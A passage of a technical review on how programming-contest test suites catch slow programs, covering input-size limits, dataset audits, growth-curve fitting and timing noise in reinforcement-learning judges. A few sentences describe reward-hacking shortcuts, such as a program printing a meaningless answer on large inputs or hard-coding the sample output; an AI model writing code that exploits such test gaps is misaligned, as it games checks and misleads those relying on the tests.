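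The prompts include a list of input shapes. For trees, the list has chains, stars, complete binary trees, and a binary tree with every node replaced by a chain of √n nodes, which is both deep and branching. For strings it has all a's, and for number problems it has large primes, powers of two and numbers with many divisors. Some of the advice is unreliable. Fu and colleagues' prompt gives about 30,000 trial divisions for 2^30, almost as many as for a prime near 10^9, but also describes the prime as 10,000 times slower. A program that divides out each factor once found needs only 30 divisions for 2^30, so the prime is about 1,000 times slower.

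Neither method, as described, runs a too-slow reference program to confirm that it fails, and a model's plausible argument can be wrong. One example from He and colleagues asks whether a number n can be turned into m, at most 5 × 10^8, by multiplying by 2 and 3. The slow program tries every sequence of multiplications, and the suggested test against it uses a small n and a large m. But starting from 1, the program makes only about ten million multiplications before every sequence passes 5 × 10^8. This takes a fraction of a second in C++, so the test would probably catch the program only in a slow language such as Python.

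Fu and colleagues check that good programs pass by running two reference solutions on every input under the problem's time and memory limits. They keep the input only if both solutions finish and agree. If a solution times out, they return the error to the model and ask it to correct the input generator, for up to three rounds. This removes inputs that would cause false timeouts, but it can also remove good tests. Fu and colleagues chose their reference solutions by running them on the tests already in the source datasets. If those tests were small, a slow solution may have passed them and been chosen as a reference. A worst-case test would then make it time out, and they would ask the model to weaken the test.

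### Large inputs and their expected outputs

Models can produce much larger test inputs by writing programs that generate them than by writing the inputs directly. A list of 100,000 numbers up to a billion takes about a million characters, which a model would have to produce piece by piece, while a program that prints the list needs only a few lines. He et al. limit each directly written input to 300 characters.

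Tests that a model writes directly are even smaller when it must also supply the answers. AceCoder, an earlier method that He and colleagues compared with their own, asks a model for 20 inputs with outputs and discards those that a second model's program fails. The model tends to write cases simple enough for it to answer correctly, and longer cases are more likely to contain a mistake and be discarded. In one problem, a cafeteria sells up to 100,000 main dishes and 100,000 side dishes, and the program must find the most expensive permitted pair. None of the remaining tests had more than five of either, so a program that tries every pair checks at most 25 pairs, compared with 10^10 at the maximum size.

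To use a large input as a test, the judge also needs the right answer to it, which has to come from a fast and trustworthy solution because brute force is too slow. He et al. show a brute-force program by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a card game with wildcards, which tries all seven letters in place of every wildcard. It gives correct answers for up to about 10 cards, but the problem statement allows up to 200,000.

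Dataset makers have to collect the reference solutions that contest judges write themselves. He et al. run up to eight human programs per problem and accept the outputs if two programs agree on more than 90% of the inputs. They tried to generate tests for 32,500 problems, but failed for 6.6% because all the supposedly correct programs were wrong, and for another 5.9% because the agreement check eliminated every output.

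For some worst-case shapes, a formula gives the answer. On a chain of 100,000 nodes with links of length 1, the distances from one end add up to n(n − 1)/2 = 4,999,950,000. This sum is too large for a 32-bit integer, so the test also catches programs that use one to store it.

For problems without a trusted fast solution, He and colleagues propose ten small tests with answers computed by brute force and one maximum-size test with no expected answer. A program passes the large test if it prints anything before the time limit. This rejects slow programs, but a program could print a meaningless answer whenever the input is large, and in reinforcement learning this shortcut would earn full reward. Fu and colleagues give an example of a similar trick, a program that recognizes the sample input from the problem statement, prints its known answer, and prints zeros for every other input.

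### Fitting a growth curve

Another way to test efficiency is to run a program on inputs of increasing size and see how fast its running time grows. Ribeiro and Guerreiro (2009), in *Improving the Automatic Evaluation of Problem Solutions in Programming Contests*, proposed this because faster computers had forced judges to use absurdly large inputs, such as a sailing ship with 100,000 masts in a 2007 IOI problem. They also objected to the time spent reading such inputs and to the hint that a stated maximum size gives contestants.

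In Ribeiro and Guerreiro's design, contestants submit a function instead of a complete program. The judge calls it repeatedly on inputs of the same size, N, until the total time is long enough to measure, then divides that time by the number of calls. This lets it time very small inputs. Ribeiro and Guerreiro tested three solutions to the problem of finding the consecutive part of a list with the largest sum, with N from 1 to 64. They then calculated the correlation between the times and functions such as N, N log N, N² and N³, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

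The correct function had the highest correlation each time. For the N³ solution, the correlation was 0.9993 with N³ and 0.9912 with N². For the linear solution, it was 0.9952 with N and 0.9927 with N log N. This was the smallest difference, and N and N log N are also hard to separate with a time limit. Ribeiro and Guerreiro acknowledge that the correlations do not prove an algorithm's complexity and hold only for the chosen test cases. Their data was random, and on random recursive trees the running time of the naive program from the start of this section would grow as n log n. The program would look efficient, so the judge still has to find the chain that makes it slow.

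*BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) automated the method for Python and applied it to 1.19 million human solutions to 3,105 contest problems. The system takes an example input and enlarges its parts, separately and together, using several methods, some of them random. It measures the running times in sandboxes and fits a curve for each complexity class by least squares, which minimizes the squared differences between the curve and the measurements. It then picks the class with the smallest error, favoring simpler classes, and combines the results from the different enlargements.

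The system's time class matched a human reviewer's for 84% of 125 sampled solutions. Chambon and colleagues had already filtered out unstable and unlikely results, so the match is probably worse on unfiltered programs. Before they filtered for stability, repeated runs gave consistent time classes 91.9% of the time. The system also needs code that splits each problem's input into its parts, and a language model wrote this code correctly for only 82% of the problems.

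The system can miss a worst case that none of its enlargements produces. It may also ignore the problem statement's rules about the input as long as the program runs, so a program that is slow only on forbidden inputs could get a bad label even though no legal test would make it time out.

Measuring growth curves takes much more CPU time than a single pass through a test suite. The experiments for *BigO(Bench)* took about 180,000 CPU hours, or about 9 minutes per labelled solution, although the total also includes work on programs written by models. By comparison, He and colleagues needed an average of 5.1 seconds of CPU time to run a program on their tests, partly because they stop at the first failure. Chambon and colleagues found that measuring each input size only once cut the computation needed for labelling to a tenth and still reproduced 96.6% of their time labels.

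## Audits of public datasets: how often slow programs pass

Researchers audit a dataset's tests by comparing the tests' verdicts with more trustworthy ones, either from a person who examines the code or from the contest's own judge. Most audits count slow programs together with wrong ones, though the oldest, from 2022, counts them separately.

### Fifty accepted programs, checked by hand

Li and colleagues built the dataset CodeContests to train AlphaCode, a system that writes contest programs. To check the dataset's tests, they picked 50 problems for which a small version of AlphaCode had written programs that passed, and examined one passing program per problem by hand. They did the same for APPS, an older dataset of 10,000 programming problems.

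Of the accepted programs, 60% were wrong for APPS, and 62% were wrong for CodeContests when it had only the tests collected from the web. The share fell to 4% after Li and colleagues added tests and removed problems that still had too few. They also counted the programs that were either wrong or too slow, and these shares were 70%, 88% and 46%. Each percentage describes 50 programs, so it converts to a whole number:

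| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Right answers but too slow | Correct and fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| CodeContests, collected tests only | 12 | 31 | 13 | 6 |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 2 | 21 | 27 |

The 46% includes the 4% that were wrong, so the share of slow positives is 42%. Later papers sometimes quote the full 46% as the share of slow programs. He and colleagues, for instance, write that 46% of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests give right answers but are too inefficient. The difference is small here, but misreading the 88% in the same way would more than triple the reported number of slow programs.

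The added tests removed nearly all the wrong programs from the sample, but the number of slow ones rose from 13 to 21. Adding tests can't make a rejected program pass, so slow programs must have filled places in the sample that wrong ones had held. Among the programs with right answers, the slow share fell from 13 of 19 to 21 of 48. Samples this small could differ that much by chance, and the final version also leaves out some of the problems.

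For the same reason, the 42% is only a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 56%.

Li and colleagues had the model write a million programs for each CodeContests problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. A model that can't find the right algorithm still has a million chances to produce a bad program that the tests miss. The audit therefore measures how often a "solved" problem was really solved under heavy sampling, not how often a typical accepted program is bad. For APPS they drew only 10,000 programs per problem, and they note that fewer samples tend to lower the rate of wrong programs, so the comparison favors APPS.

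AlphaCode's best model solved 34.2% of the CodeContests problems held out from its training, with at most ten submissions per problem, but these tests also accepted correct programs that were too slow. AlphaCode's rankings in Codeforces contests don't have this problem because Codeforces itself judged the programs.

### What fits into 400 characters

The slow programs passed because the dataset had almost no large tests. Codeforces shows a problem's tests after the contest, but it cuts off any test longer than about 400 characters, so a dataset maker can copy only the short ones.

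Li and colleagues made their additional tests by changing the short ones. They flipped bits in binary inputs, raised or lowered whole numbers, and swapped or replaced letters in strings. They kept a new input if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it, and they stopped at 200 new tests per problem. These changes can produce an unusual case that a wrong program mishandles. But none of them makes a list longer, so a problem can end up with 200 new tests and still have no large input.

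A six-digit number and the space after it take up seven characters, so 400 characters hold about 57 such numbers. At 10^8 steps a second, an n³ program needs 0.002 seconds for a list of that length and an n⁴ program needs 0.1 seconds. Both pass easily, even if the problem allows 200,000 numbers and the judges intended an n log n solution. Even on a string of 400 letters, an n³ program takes 0.64 seconds, which is within a typical limit.

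Exponential programs, by contrast, can fail even on short inputs. A program that tries every subset of 57 numbers would take about 46 years to go through all 2^57 cases. Under a 2-second limit, it can handle at most 27 numbers. The obvious program for Backspace, which tries every way of swapping letters for backspaces, would therefore fail a visible test with a single string of 100 letters. Such programs pass only if every test is much smaller than the 400 characters allow, as in the AceCoder tests for the cafeteria problem, which had at most five dishes of each kind.

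The cut does little harm when the whole input is one or two large numbers. The number 10^9 takes ten characters, so a dataset maker can copy the maximum-size test, and a program that counts from 1 to 10^9 needs 10 seconds and fails. Raising or lowering the number usually leaves it large too, but the change can still spoil a worst-case test. For example, adding 1 to a large prime gives an even number, so a program that looks for divisors stops at 2.

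### How long the tests take

Chambon and colleagues measured how small these tests are when they prepared CodeContests for training models to write faster code. They ran correct human Python programs on the original tests and on two new sets, one meant to catch wrong answers and one meant to take longer to run. The table covers the 1,000 problems in their final training set. The lengths include input and expected output.

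| Tests | Median length in characters | Mean time | Time that 99% of tests stay within | Share over 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 to 31, depending on the type | 0.088 s | 0.463 s | 0.4% |
| Added to catch wrong answers | 36 | 0.137 s | 1.378 s | 1.5% |
| Added to take longer | 928 | 0.334 s | 3.710 s | 6.9% |

At 31 characters, a typical original test is far below the 400-character cutoff and has room for about four six-digit numbers. The median time on the original tests was 0.065 seconds. Problems whose tests required almost no computation took about as long, so most of that time is probably Python starting up.

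If so, a correct program computes for only about 0.023 seconds on an average original test. Another program could do more than 80 times as much work and still finish within 2 seconds. Even on a test that takes 0.463 seconds, it could do almost five times as much. Much slower programs could therefore finish in time, but these timings don't show how many do, because Chambon and colleagues timed only correct programs here.

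They also asked how many problems have tests that differ enough in running time to be useful for comparing programs by speed. For each test, they averaged the times of the correct programs. They then took the range of the middle half of these averages and divided it by their median:

spread = (75th percentile − 25th percentile) / median

A problem qualifies if its spread is at least 0.3. If the middle half of its tests take between 0.064 and 0.067 seconds, with a median of 0.065, the spread is 0.05 and the problem does not qualify. If they take between 0.07 and 0.14 seconds, with a median of 0.1, the spread is 0.7 and it qualifies.

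Chambon and colleagues applied this to 2,423 problems. At most 3.8% qualified with any one of the three types of original tests. With the tests added to catch wrong answers, 15.2% qualified, and with those added to take longer to run, 48.2% did.

The spread compares tests with each other, so these percentages are not the share of problems on which the tests can distinguish fast programs from slow ones. Chambon and colleagues chose this measure because the spread between programs depends on which human solutions happen to be in the collection. But twenty tests for a problem, all of maximum size, could have almost no spread and still reject every n² program. The low figure for the original tests is a bad sign mainly because those tests are also so short.

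Even the tests added to take longer are mostly small. The median test is 928 characters long, enough for about 130 six-digit numbers, which an n³ program can process in 0.02 seconds. One reason is that only a third of the inputs in this set were meant to be large, while the rest were edge cases or resembled the examples in the problem statement. A few large tests are enough to reject a slow program, so the slowest tests matter more than the median.

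LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that developers use to compare models, also has short tests. Chambon and colleagues counted about 35 tests per problem, typically a few dozen characters long. They ran one trained model's programs under several time limits. Cutting the limit from 10 seconds to 2 lowered the share that passed only from 44.2% to 42.0%. With a limit of 0.1 seconds, 30.6% still passed.

Judging by the lengths of the tests, small inputs are a more likely explanation than good tests for a result that barely changes between time limits of 2 and 10 seconds. Slow programs finish almost as quickly as fast ones on tiny inputs, so if most inputs are tiny, a stricter limit rejects few additional programs until it approaches the time Python takes to start. Good tests could also produce a stable result, because contest judges try to leave a wide gap between the running times of good and slow programs.

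### Comparison with official verdicts

He et al. compared test suites on a much larger scale. They took 1,253 problems, 600 from Codeforces and 653 from AtCoder, and had three models write ten programs for each. They submitted the Codeforces programs to the site itself and ran the AtCoder programs on official tests that had become public. They then checked how well three test suites reproduced the resulting verdicts: their own HardTests, the CodeContests tests, and those of TACO, a dataset of about 26,000 problems with inputs written directly by a language model.

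The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the weakest of the three models. Each cell lists precision, then recall, and the official verdict determines which programs count as good. The difficulty levels come from the programming site Luogu.

| Tests | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 96% / 80% | 76% / 81% | 54% / 65% | 18% / 90% |
| CodeContests | 93% / 93% | 64% / 86% | 39% / 66% | 11% / 100% |
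| HardTests, directly written inputs only | 88% / 99% | 44% / 99% | 29% / 76% | 8% / 95% |
| HardTests, complete | 95% / 98% | 95% / 98% | 71% / 75% | 56% / 95% |

Of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests on the hardest problems, 90% should have failed when a weaker model wrote them, compared with 42% when GPT-4o did.

Precision depends on the programs as well as on the tests. Suppose a suite accepts every good program and 2% of the bad ones. If 500 of a model's 1,000 programs are good, the suite accepts those and 10 bad ones, so its precision is 98%. If only 5 are good, it accepts those and about 20 bad ones, so its precision is 20%. Precision is therefore low on hard problems partly because models rarely solve them. The models in this audit date from 2024, and the same tests would probably have higher precision with a current model that solves more of the problems.

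The results for the hardest problems also rest on few good programs. Their recall figures are exactly 90%, 95% and 100%, which suggests that the small model solved very few of these problems. The CodeContests row is limited too, because that dataset contains hardly any AtCoder problems and He and colleagues had to rebuild the tests for them from the published description of the method.

The third row of the table comes closest to measuring the effect of test size. It uses only the inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, which have at most 300 characters, like the short tests visible on Codeforces. These tests had an average precision of 42% for the small model's programs across the four difficulty levels. Adding inputs from random generators raised precision to 65%, and adding generators designed to catch slow and otherwise flawed programs raised it to 79%. Recall fell by less than one percentage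 point.

Which of the two additions helped more depended on the problem's level. At level 2, random generators raised precision from 44% to 53%, and the targeted ones then raised it to 95%. At level 4 and above, random generators raised precision from 8% to 48%, and the targeted ones added another 8 points. But the generators made the inputs more varied as well as larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from catching slow programs.

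He and colleagues also tested the suites on human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems. Their tests averaged 79% precision, about the same as CodeContests (78%) and TACO (81%), but had higher recall, at 93% against 86% and 81%. The researchers argue that the results differ between models and humans because less skilled programmers more often write programs that are correct but slow, which large tests are better at catching.

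In support, they report that TLE made up 30.0% of the official rejections of the models' programs but only 14.9% of the rejections of human programs. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it. Some programs that received TLE may also have been incorrect. The human submissions were for a different set of problems, and contestants can test and improve a program before submitting it, while the models' programs all went straight to judging. For the AtCoder problems, He and colleagues ran the official tests themselves, so the number of timeouts also depends on their machines.

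### Why models' programs time out

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, examined why such programs run out of time. They gave 1,651 problems from AtCoder and the Japanese site AIZU to six models in five programming languages, then read roughly 30 failed programs for each kind of failure. The timeouts often came from brute force, or from repeating a slow operation, such as sorting a whole list, after every small change.

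In one example, the program must count the triples (a, b, c) of numbers from 1 to N for which a + b, b + c and c + a are all multiples of K. A model's program tried all N³ triples. The three conditions force a, b and c to leave the same remainder when divided by K, and twice that remainder must be a multiple of K, so the remainder is 0 or, if K is even, K/2. A fast program counts the numbers with each of these remainders, cubes the counts and adds them. For N = 2,000, the slow program needs 8 × 10^9 steps, or 80 seconds.

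In another example, the program must add numbers to a list one at a time and reverse the whole list after each addition. A model's program performed every reversal, which takes about n² steps for n numbers. A faster program keeps track of the list's direction and adds each number at the appropriate end, which takes about n steps.

The 400-character cut would affect these two problems differently. The input for the first is only N and K, so a dataset maker could copy a maximum-size test, and the slow program would fail. The second needs the whole list as input, so the longest visible test would hold about 57 numbers, and the slow program would finish it immediately.

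Timeouts were more common on hard problems. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, they rose from 7% of test runs at the easiest of four difficulty levels to 24% at the hardest, and for GPT-4.1 mini, from 1% to 6%. Both are well behind current models, so the exact rates are out of date.

These rates may also be too low for the models tested. Nogueira and colleagues set each limit at three times the slowest reference solution's longest running time, so one inefficient solution makes the limit lenient. They also had the missing tests for 255 problems written by a language model, which couldn't write out very large inputs.

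To check that their tests were thorough, they measured what share of the reference programs' lines the tests run, and found an average of 97.1%. High coverage helps catch wrong answers, but it is little evidence that the tests catch slow programs. A test with N = 3 runs every line of a program with three nested loops in no noticeable time.

### When the tests reject correct programs

An audit of accepted programs can find incorrect programs that pass the tests, but not correct programs that fail them. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for both errors by running human submissions with known official verdicts on the CodeContests tests. They used up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each of 10,166 problems, 1.72 million submissions in all.

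For more than 4,000 of these problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. A model trained on such a problem would rarely earn a reward, even for a correct program. Wang and colleagues give two main reasons: some problems have several right answers but the dataset accepts only one, and many tests break the rules in the problem statement.

The second fault comes from making new tests by changing existing ones. If a file begins with the number 5 and then lists five values, raising the 5 to a 6 produces a file with a missing value. Correct programs may crash on it or print something meaningless. For each problem, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a program to check whether an input follows the rules. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests passed. The checking programs can omit a rule, so the true share of valid tests could be lower.

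They then replaced all the tests with new ones from generators that a language model wrote. A problem counted as reliable if its tests accepted at least 90% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones. With about 98 new tests per problem, almost twice as many problems were reliable as with the old tests. With only 25 new tests each, about a quarter of the old number, the increase was still over 80%.

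He and colleagues found much higher recall for CodeContests, between 86% and 90% on average. The two results don't necessarily conflict. He and colleagues rebuilt the tests for more than half of the problems they gave to models, and a model's correct programs come mostly from problems that are easy for it.

Wang and colleagues avoid the difficulty with precision by measuring the share of incorrect submissions that the tests reject, which doesn't depend on how many submissions are correct. But they count slow and wrong submissions together, so their results don't show how many slow programs pass. Their rates also describe people's mistakes, and the timeouts that He and colleagues counted suggest that models make different ones.

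Chambon and colleagues did a similar check in 2026 on human Python submissions to a sample of 257 CodeContests problems. They first removed submissions marked correct that failed the original tests when run again. The share of incorrect submissions that passed the original tests averaged 8.3% across problems, but the median was 0.6%. Most problems therefore had adequate tests, and a minority had very bad ones. On one problem, 71% of the 7,627 incorrect submissions passed.

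With newly generated tests, the average share of incorrect programs that pass fell from 8.3% to 2.1%. This isn't comparable to the 62% that Li and colleagues found with the original tests, which is the share of passing programs that are incorrect. If a model rarely finds a correct solution, most of the programs that pass can still be incorrect, even when the tests accept only 2% of incorrect programs.

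The stronger tests also rejected more correct submissions. Before Chambon and colleagues filtered the new tests, the average share of correct submissions that passed fell from almost 100% to 90%. On one problem, only 2 of 17 still passed, mainly because the new inputs took too long to process. These programs had met the time limit in the original contest, so many of the rejections were probably false timeouts. Chambon and colleagues therefore treat a test as unsuitable for checking correctness if more than 20% of the correct submissions time out on it. This rule protects correct programs, but it can also remove a worst-case test that the contest's judges had missed.

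The official verdict can be wrong. On another problem, the new tests rejected about 7% of the submissions marked correct, and Chambon and colleagues confirmed by hand that these programs had real bugs. The USACO program that sorted cows into groups had also earned full marks although it was too slow. If an audit treats the official verdict as the truth, correctly rejecting such a program lowers a test suite's measured recall.

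## Repeated runs: how much the measured time of one program varies

The measured time of an unchanged program varies between runs, so the program can meet the time limit on one run and exceed it on the next. An audit that runs each program once misses this variation. Chambon and colleagues cite a warning from PIE, a dataset of slow programs and faster rewrites by Shypula and colleagues (2024): two identical programs could appear to differ in speed by a factor of 1.91. The tests were small, so the difference may have been only a few hundredths of a second. A difference that small hardly matters for a 2-second limit, but it makes a comparison of speeds unreliable.

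### Why the time changes

Mareš (2011), in *Fairness of Time Constraints*, describes most of the physical causes.

- Clock speed: many processors run faster when most of their cores are idle. The server in SoSy-Lab's *Reliable Benchmarking* normally runs at 2.6 GHz but reaches 3.4 GHz when only one core is busy, so a program could take about 30% longer there once the other cores have work.
- Caches: a program runs faster if its data is already in the cache, which depends on where the operating system put the data and on what ran before.
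- Memory contention: cores share the connection to main memory, so two programs that use a lot of memory slow each other down even on separate cores.
- Neighbours: on a rented cloud machine, other customers' programs compete for the same hardware. Dietrich and Kostka write that judges who want errors of only a few percent must avoid such machines and judge one program at a time on each of their own.
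- Start-up: the sandbox and the language's interpreter have to start before the program does any work, which takes about as long for a short test as for a long one.
- Scheduling: the operating system briefly interrupts a program to run other tasks, and sometimes moves it to another core, where it has to fill the cache again.

### Contest submissions, run again

Mareš measured the combined effect with real submissions from the 2009 IOI, on four machines. In one experiment, he ran a single submission on the same input many times. On one machine, the times were almost normally distributed (a bell curve), with 69% of runs within one standard deviation of the mean and all within four. On another, 98% were within two standard deviations of the mean, but 0.2% were more than six away. In a normal distribution, only about two runs in a billion would be that far out.

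Mareš then ran all the submissions for one task five times each. The standard deviation was typically about 2% of the running time. It grew in proportion to the running time, with almost no fixed part, which suggests that the error consists of many small delays spread over the whole run.

If the standard deviation is 2% of the average time, only programs very close to the limit are at risk. If a program averages 1.94 seconds and the limit is 2 seconds, roughly the situation vok8 described, the limit is 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the program fails about 6% of the time. At an average of 1.8 seconds, the limit is more than five standard deviations away, so only a rare large delay could cause a failure. An intended solution that takes half the limit, as the usual contest rules require, is safe from both ordinary variation and these large delays.

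These figures are for judging one submission at a time. When Mareš judged four at once on a four-core machine, a task that needed a lot of memory took almost 20% longer on average, and its times varied much more. A task that needed little memory was affected much less, probably because its data fit in the cache. When a submission ran alone, giving it a higher priority or tying it to one core made its times vary more.

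Times can also be repeatable without being realistic. In one task, the submission had to answer about 100,000 queries from a separate judge program, and constant switching between the two programs made it far slower than when it read the same queries from a file. Repeated runs within one set-up again varied by only about 2%. Such a set-up can be fair to contestants only if the judges also measured their reference solutions in it.

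The simplest remedy is to run a program again when its time is close to the limit, as Mareš suggests. According to Dietrich and Kostka, organizers have traditionally run such programs several times and checked whether any run finished in time. With three independent attempts, the program that averages 1.94 seconds fails 0.02% of the time instead of 6%, but a program that averages 2.06 seconds passes about 20% of the time instead of 7%. This matters little if the judges left a wide gap, because a program with a much slower algorithm still fails all three times.

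### Fixed and proportional noise

Chambon and colleagues use a model with two kinds of noise:

observed time = true time × (1 + proportional noise) + fixed noise

Proportional noise, like the 2% in the contest experiments, grows with the running time. Fixed noise comes from tasks such as sending the program to a machine and starting it there, and its typical size is the same however long the program runs.

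A fixed delay of 53 milliseconds adds less than 3% to a 2-second run but more than doubles a run of 50 milliseconds. Chambon and colleagues calculate that 53 milliseconds would be at least half the measured time for 75.9% of program runs on LiveCodeBench tests, which means those runs took no more than 106 milliseconds. The share is still 52.4% for DMC-Optim, which they built from CodeContests with tests meant to take longer.

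The 53 milliseconds is a constant shift, not random noise, that Chambon and colleagues found when they compared old and new timings on the same execution service. They could correct for it there, and they use it only to indicate the likely scale of fixed noise. When they repeated runs on that service within a short period, the standard deviation averaged 12.4 milliseconds, about a quarter as much.

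Fixed noise of either size rarely changes a verdict under an ordinary time limit. A program that takes 0.1 seconds passes a 2-second limit even if noise adds 53 milliseconds. Few LiveCodeBench runs end between 2 and 10 seconds, so noise is unlikely to change verdicts at either limit. A developer who wants the verdict to depend on speed has to lower the limit to a few tenths of a second, where fixed noise does matter. Even a limit that low may barely separate models. At 0.1 seconds, eight models trained in different ways all scored between 29.6% and 30.6% on LiveCodeBench.

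### A time limit against a test-by-test comparison

Chambon and colleagues also simulated how well noisy times can identify the faster of two correct programs. Program A was about 20% slower than program B on average, but each program's time varied at random from test to test, so B was slower on about a sixth of the tests. They simulated two kinds of problem. One resembled LiveCodeBench, with 35 tests and a median time of 0.1 seconds. The other was meant to resemble DMC-Optim, with 122 tests and a median time of 2.7 seconds.

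They compared two ways of choosing the winner. Under a time limit, B wins only if it meets the limit on every test and A misses it on at least one. In a test-by-test comparison, the program that was faster on more tests wins. To favor the time-limit method, they mostly used the limit that worked best in hindsight.

With proportional noise, both methods gradually became less accurate, and the gap between them was modest. With fixed noise of around 100 milliseconds on the short tests, the time limit was right only about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the comparison was clearly more accurate. On the long tests, both methods tolerated much more noise, though the comparison was still more accurate.

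A simplified calculation shows why the comparison still works despite the noise. Suppose B takes 0.09 seconds on every test and A takes 0.11, and every measurement has random error with the same standard deviation, 0.1 seconds. B then appears faster on only 56% of tests. But it wins the majority of 35 tests about 75% of the time, and the majority of 122 tests about 88% of the time, because the errors partly cancel. Whether a program passes a time limit, by contrast, depends on its slowest measured test, which here is usually the one that noise delayed most.

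The simulation makes DMC-Optim look better than it is. DMC-Optim's long tests have a median running time of 2.7 seconds in the simulation, but in the real training problems the median for the tests meant to take longer was 0.099 seconds, the same as in the simulated LiveCodeBench. Only a minority of the real tests run long enough for the better results to apply.

The simulation's result matters for developers who want to reward the faster of two good programs, or who set very short limits because their tests are small. It isn't an argument against ordinary time limits, because a contest judge doesn't need to tell apart two programs that differ by 20%, and 100 milliseconds of noise is irrelevant when large tests leave a wide gap between good and slow algorithms.

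### Training workers and isolated machines

During reinforcement learning, it is simplest to run a model's programs on the training workers, the machines that already run the model. Chambon and colleagues compared the local sandbox they had used on these workers with a remote service that gives each program its own processor cores. The local sandbox measured wall-clock time and ran a program's tests one after another in a single process, so data left over from one test could affect the next.

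To see how much local timings varied, they reran unchanged programs on 23 problems, 425 times in all. For each test, they ranked the program's time among those of human solutions, from 0% for the fastest to 100% for the slowest, and averaged the ranks over the tests. The gap between a program's best and worst average rank averaged 41.2 percentage points and reached 73.7, enough for the same code to look faster than most human solutions on one run and slower than most on another.

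The 41.2-point gap is between the highest and lowest of about 18 runs per problem, and such a gap tends to widen with more runs. The standard deviation was 11.0 points, so two runs picked at random would typically differ by about 12 points. That is still enough to make a reward unreliable if it depends on reaching the fastest 30%.

| Measurement | Local sandbox | Isolated service |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a program's average rank | 11.0 points | 2.1 points |
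| Problems whose tests seem to differ enough in running time | 81.1% | 48.2% |
| One 32B model's programs that pass with a 0.1-second limit | 17.9% | 0.8% |

The second row uses the measure of spread from Chambon and colleagues' audit. More problems qualified with local timings, most likely because noise also makes times differ. A developer who selected problems this way could choose some of them because their timings were noisy.

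The last row shows that the local sandbox also reported much shorter times. With a 10-second limit, the two systems gave similar results for the same programs, but at 0.1 seconds the local pass rate was 21 times that of the isolated service. Two smaller models also ranked in the opposite order locally. The one trained for speed passed more often than the other on the isolated service (0.56% against 0.28%) but less often locally (11.2% against 14.1%).

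Chambon and colleagues tried four kinds of formula for converting local sandbox times into isolated ones. They tested each on 36,660 pairs of timings, predicting the times for a problem left out of the fit. All four predicted worse than using the average time for every run, with R² between −0.360 and −0.057. The local sandbox was therefore not just faster by a constant factor, and a developer couldn't correct its timings afterwards or mix them with timings from the service.

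The reruns took place outside training, so they don't include the extra load from a model writing programs on the same machine. To imitate that load, Chambon and colleagues ran 724 local timing jobs with different amounts of added processor load. Without added load, 294 of the jobs (41%) failed to complete. With added load equal to half the machine's capacity, 485 failed, and with twice its capacity, 613 failed. Some failures came from running out of memory. Because so many jobs failed even without added load, part of the problem was probably this particular sandbox, and times measured in a better one might vary less. *BigO(Bench)* also timed programs in sandboxes, but as a separate job that did not have to share its machines with a model in training.

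The isolated service gave much steadier timings. Chambon and colleagues ran 10,841 human solutions to 33 problems about 20 times each, which produced 26.7 million timings. For one program on one test, the standard deviation averaged 9.1% of the running time. That is several times the 2% in Mareš's experiments, probably because most of these runs were short. A standard deviation of 10 milliseconds is 10% of a 0.1-second run but 0.5% of a 2-second one, and Mareš chose inputs so that programs would not finish too quickly.

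Even so, differences between programs and tests accounted for about 97% of the variation in these timings, and repeated measurement for only about 1%. These figures may slightly understate the variation between repeated runs, because Chambon and colleagues left out a few runs that were too unstable. They also cover only a short period, and the service's speed drifted over longer ones.

### From noise to false timeouts

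Small errors add up because a program has to pass every test. If noise pushes a correct program over the limit on a share f of tests, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false timeout in a suite of n tests is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Chambon and colleagues use the same formula for tests on which their execution service fails to return a result. The table gives its results for false timeouts in suites of 35 tests (as in LiveCodeBench), 120 tests (DMC-Optim) and 204 tests (the final version of CodeContests).

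| False timeouts per test | 35 tests | 120 tests | 204 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 3.4% | 11.3% | 18.5% |
| 1% | 29.7% | 70.1% | 87.1% |

To reject no more than 1% of correct programs with 120 tests, the judge can allow only about one false timeout in 12,000 tests.

The effect on training can be larger than one would expect from these percentages. Suppose all eight programs in a GRPO group are correct and each has an 11.3% chance of a false timeout. All eight advantages would be zero without timing noise, but at least one program is rejected 62% of the time. If exactly one is rejected, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. Training then strongly discourages a correct program only because of a delay on the machine.

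The formula assumes that a correct program is equally likely to time out on every test, which is rarely true. Under a 2-second limit, a correct program that takes 0.1 seconds on 117 tests and 1.94 seconds on the other three is at risk only on those three. If the risk on each is 6%, the program fails 17% of the time. A correct program that never takes more than a second almost always passes. False timeouts therefore mostly affect programs that are already fairly slow, such as those written in Python, and adding small tests to a suite barely increases the risk.

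False timeouts caused by load also tend to occur together, because a busy machine slows down every program running on it. Suppose the machine is overloaded 1% of the time, and that 10% of a correct program's tests time out during those periods and none do otherwise. The average is still 0.1% per test. But if each program runs entirely within a busy or a quiet period, only about 1% of correct programs fail a suite of 120 tests, instead of the 11.3% that would fail if timeouts were independent.

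Clustering lowers the total number of wrong rejections, but nearly every correct program that runs in a busy period fails. If all eight programs in a group run then, they all get the same reward and the group teaches the model nothing. If only some of them do, the advantages depend on when each program ran. Training can itself cause the overload by sending many programs to be tested at once.

Rerunning a rejected program also works less well when false timeouts cluster. If they are independent and affect 0.1% of tests, repeating a failed test reduces the rate to one in a million. But during an overload like the one above, an immediate repeat still has a 10% chance of timing out, and it adds to the load. The judge has to wait until the machine is less busy or use a different machine.

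## Instruction counts and recalibration: carrying a limit between machines

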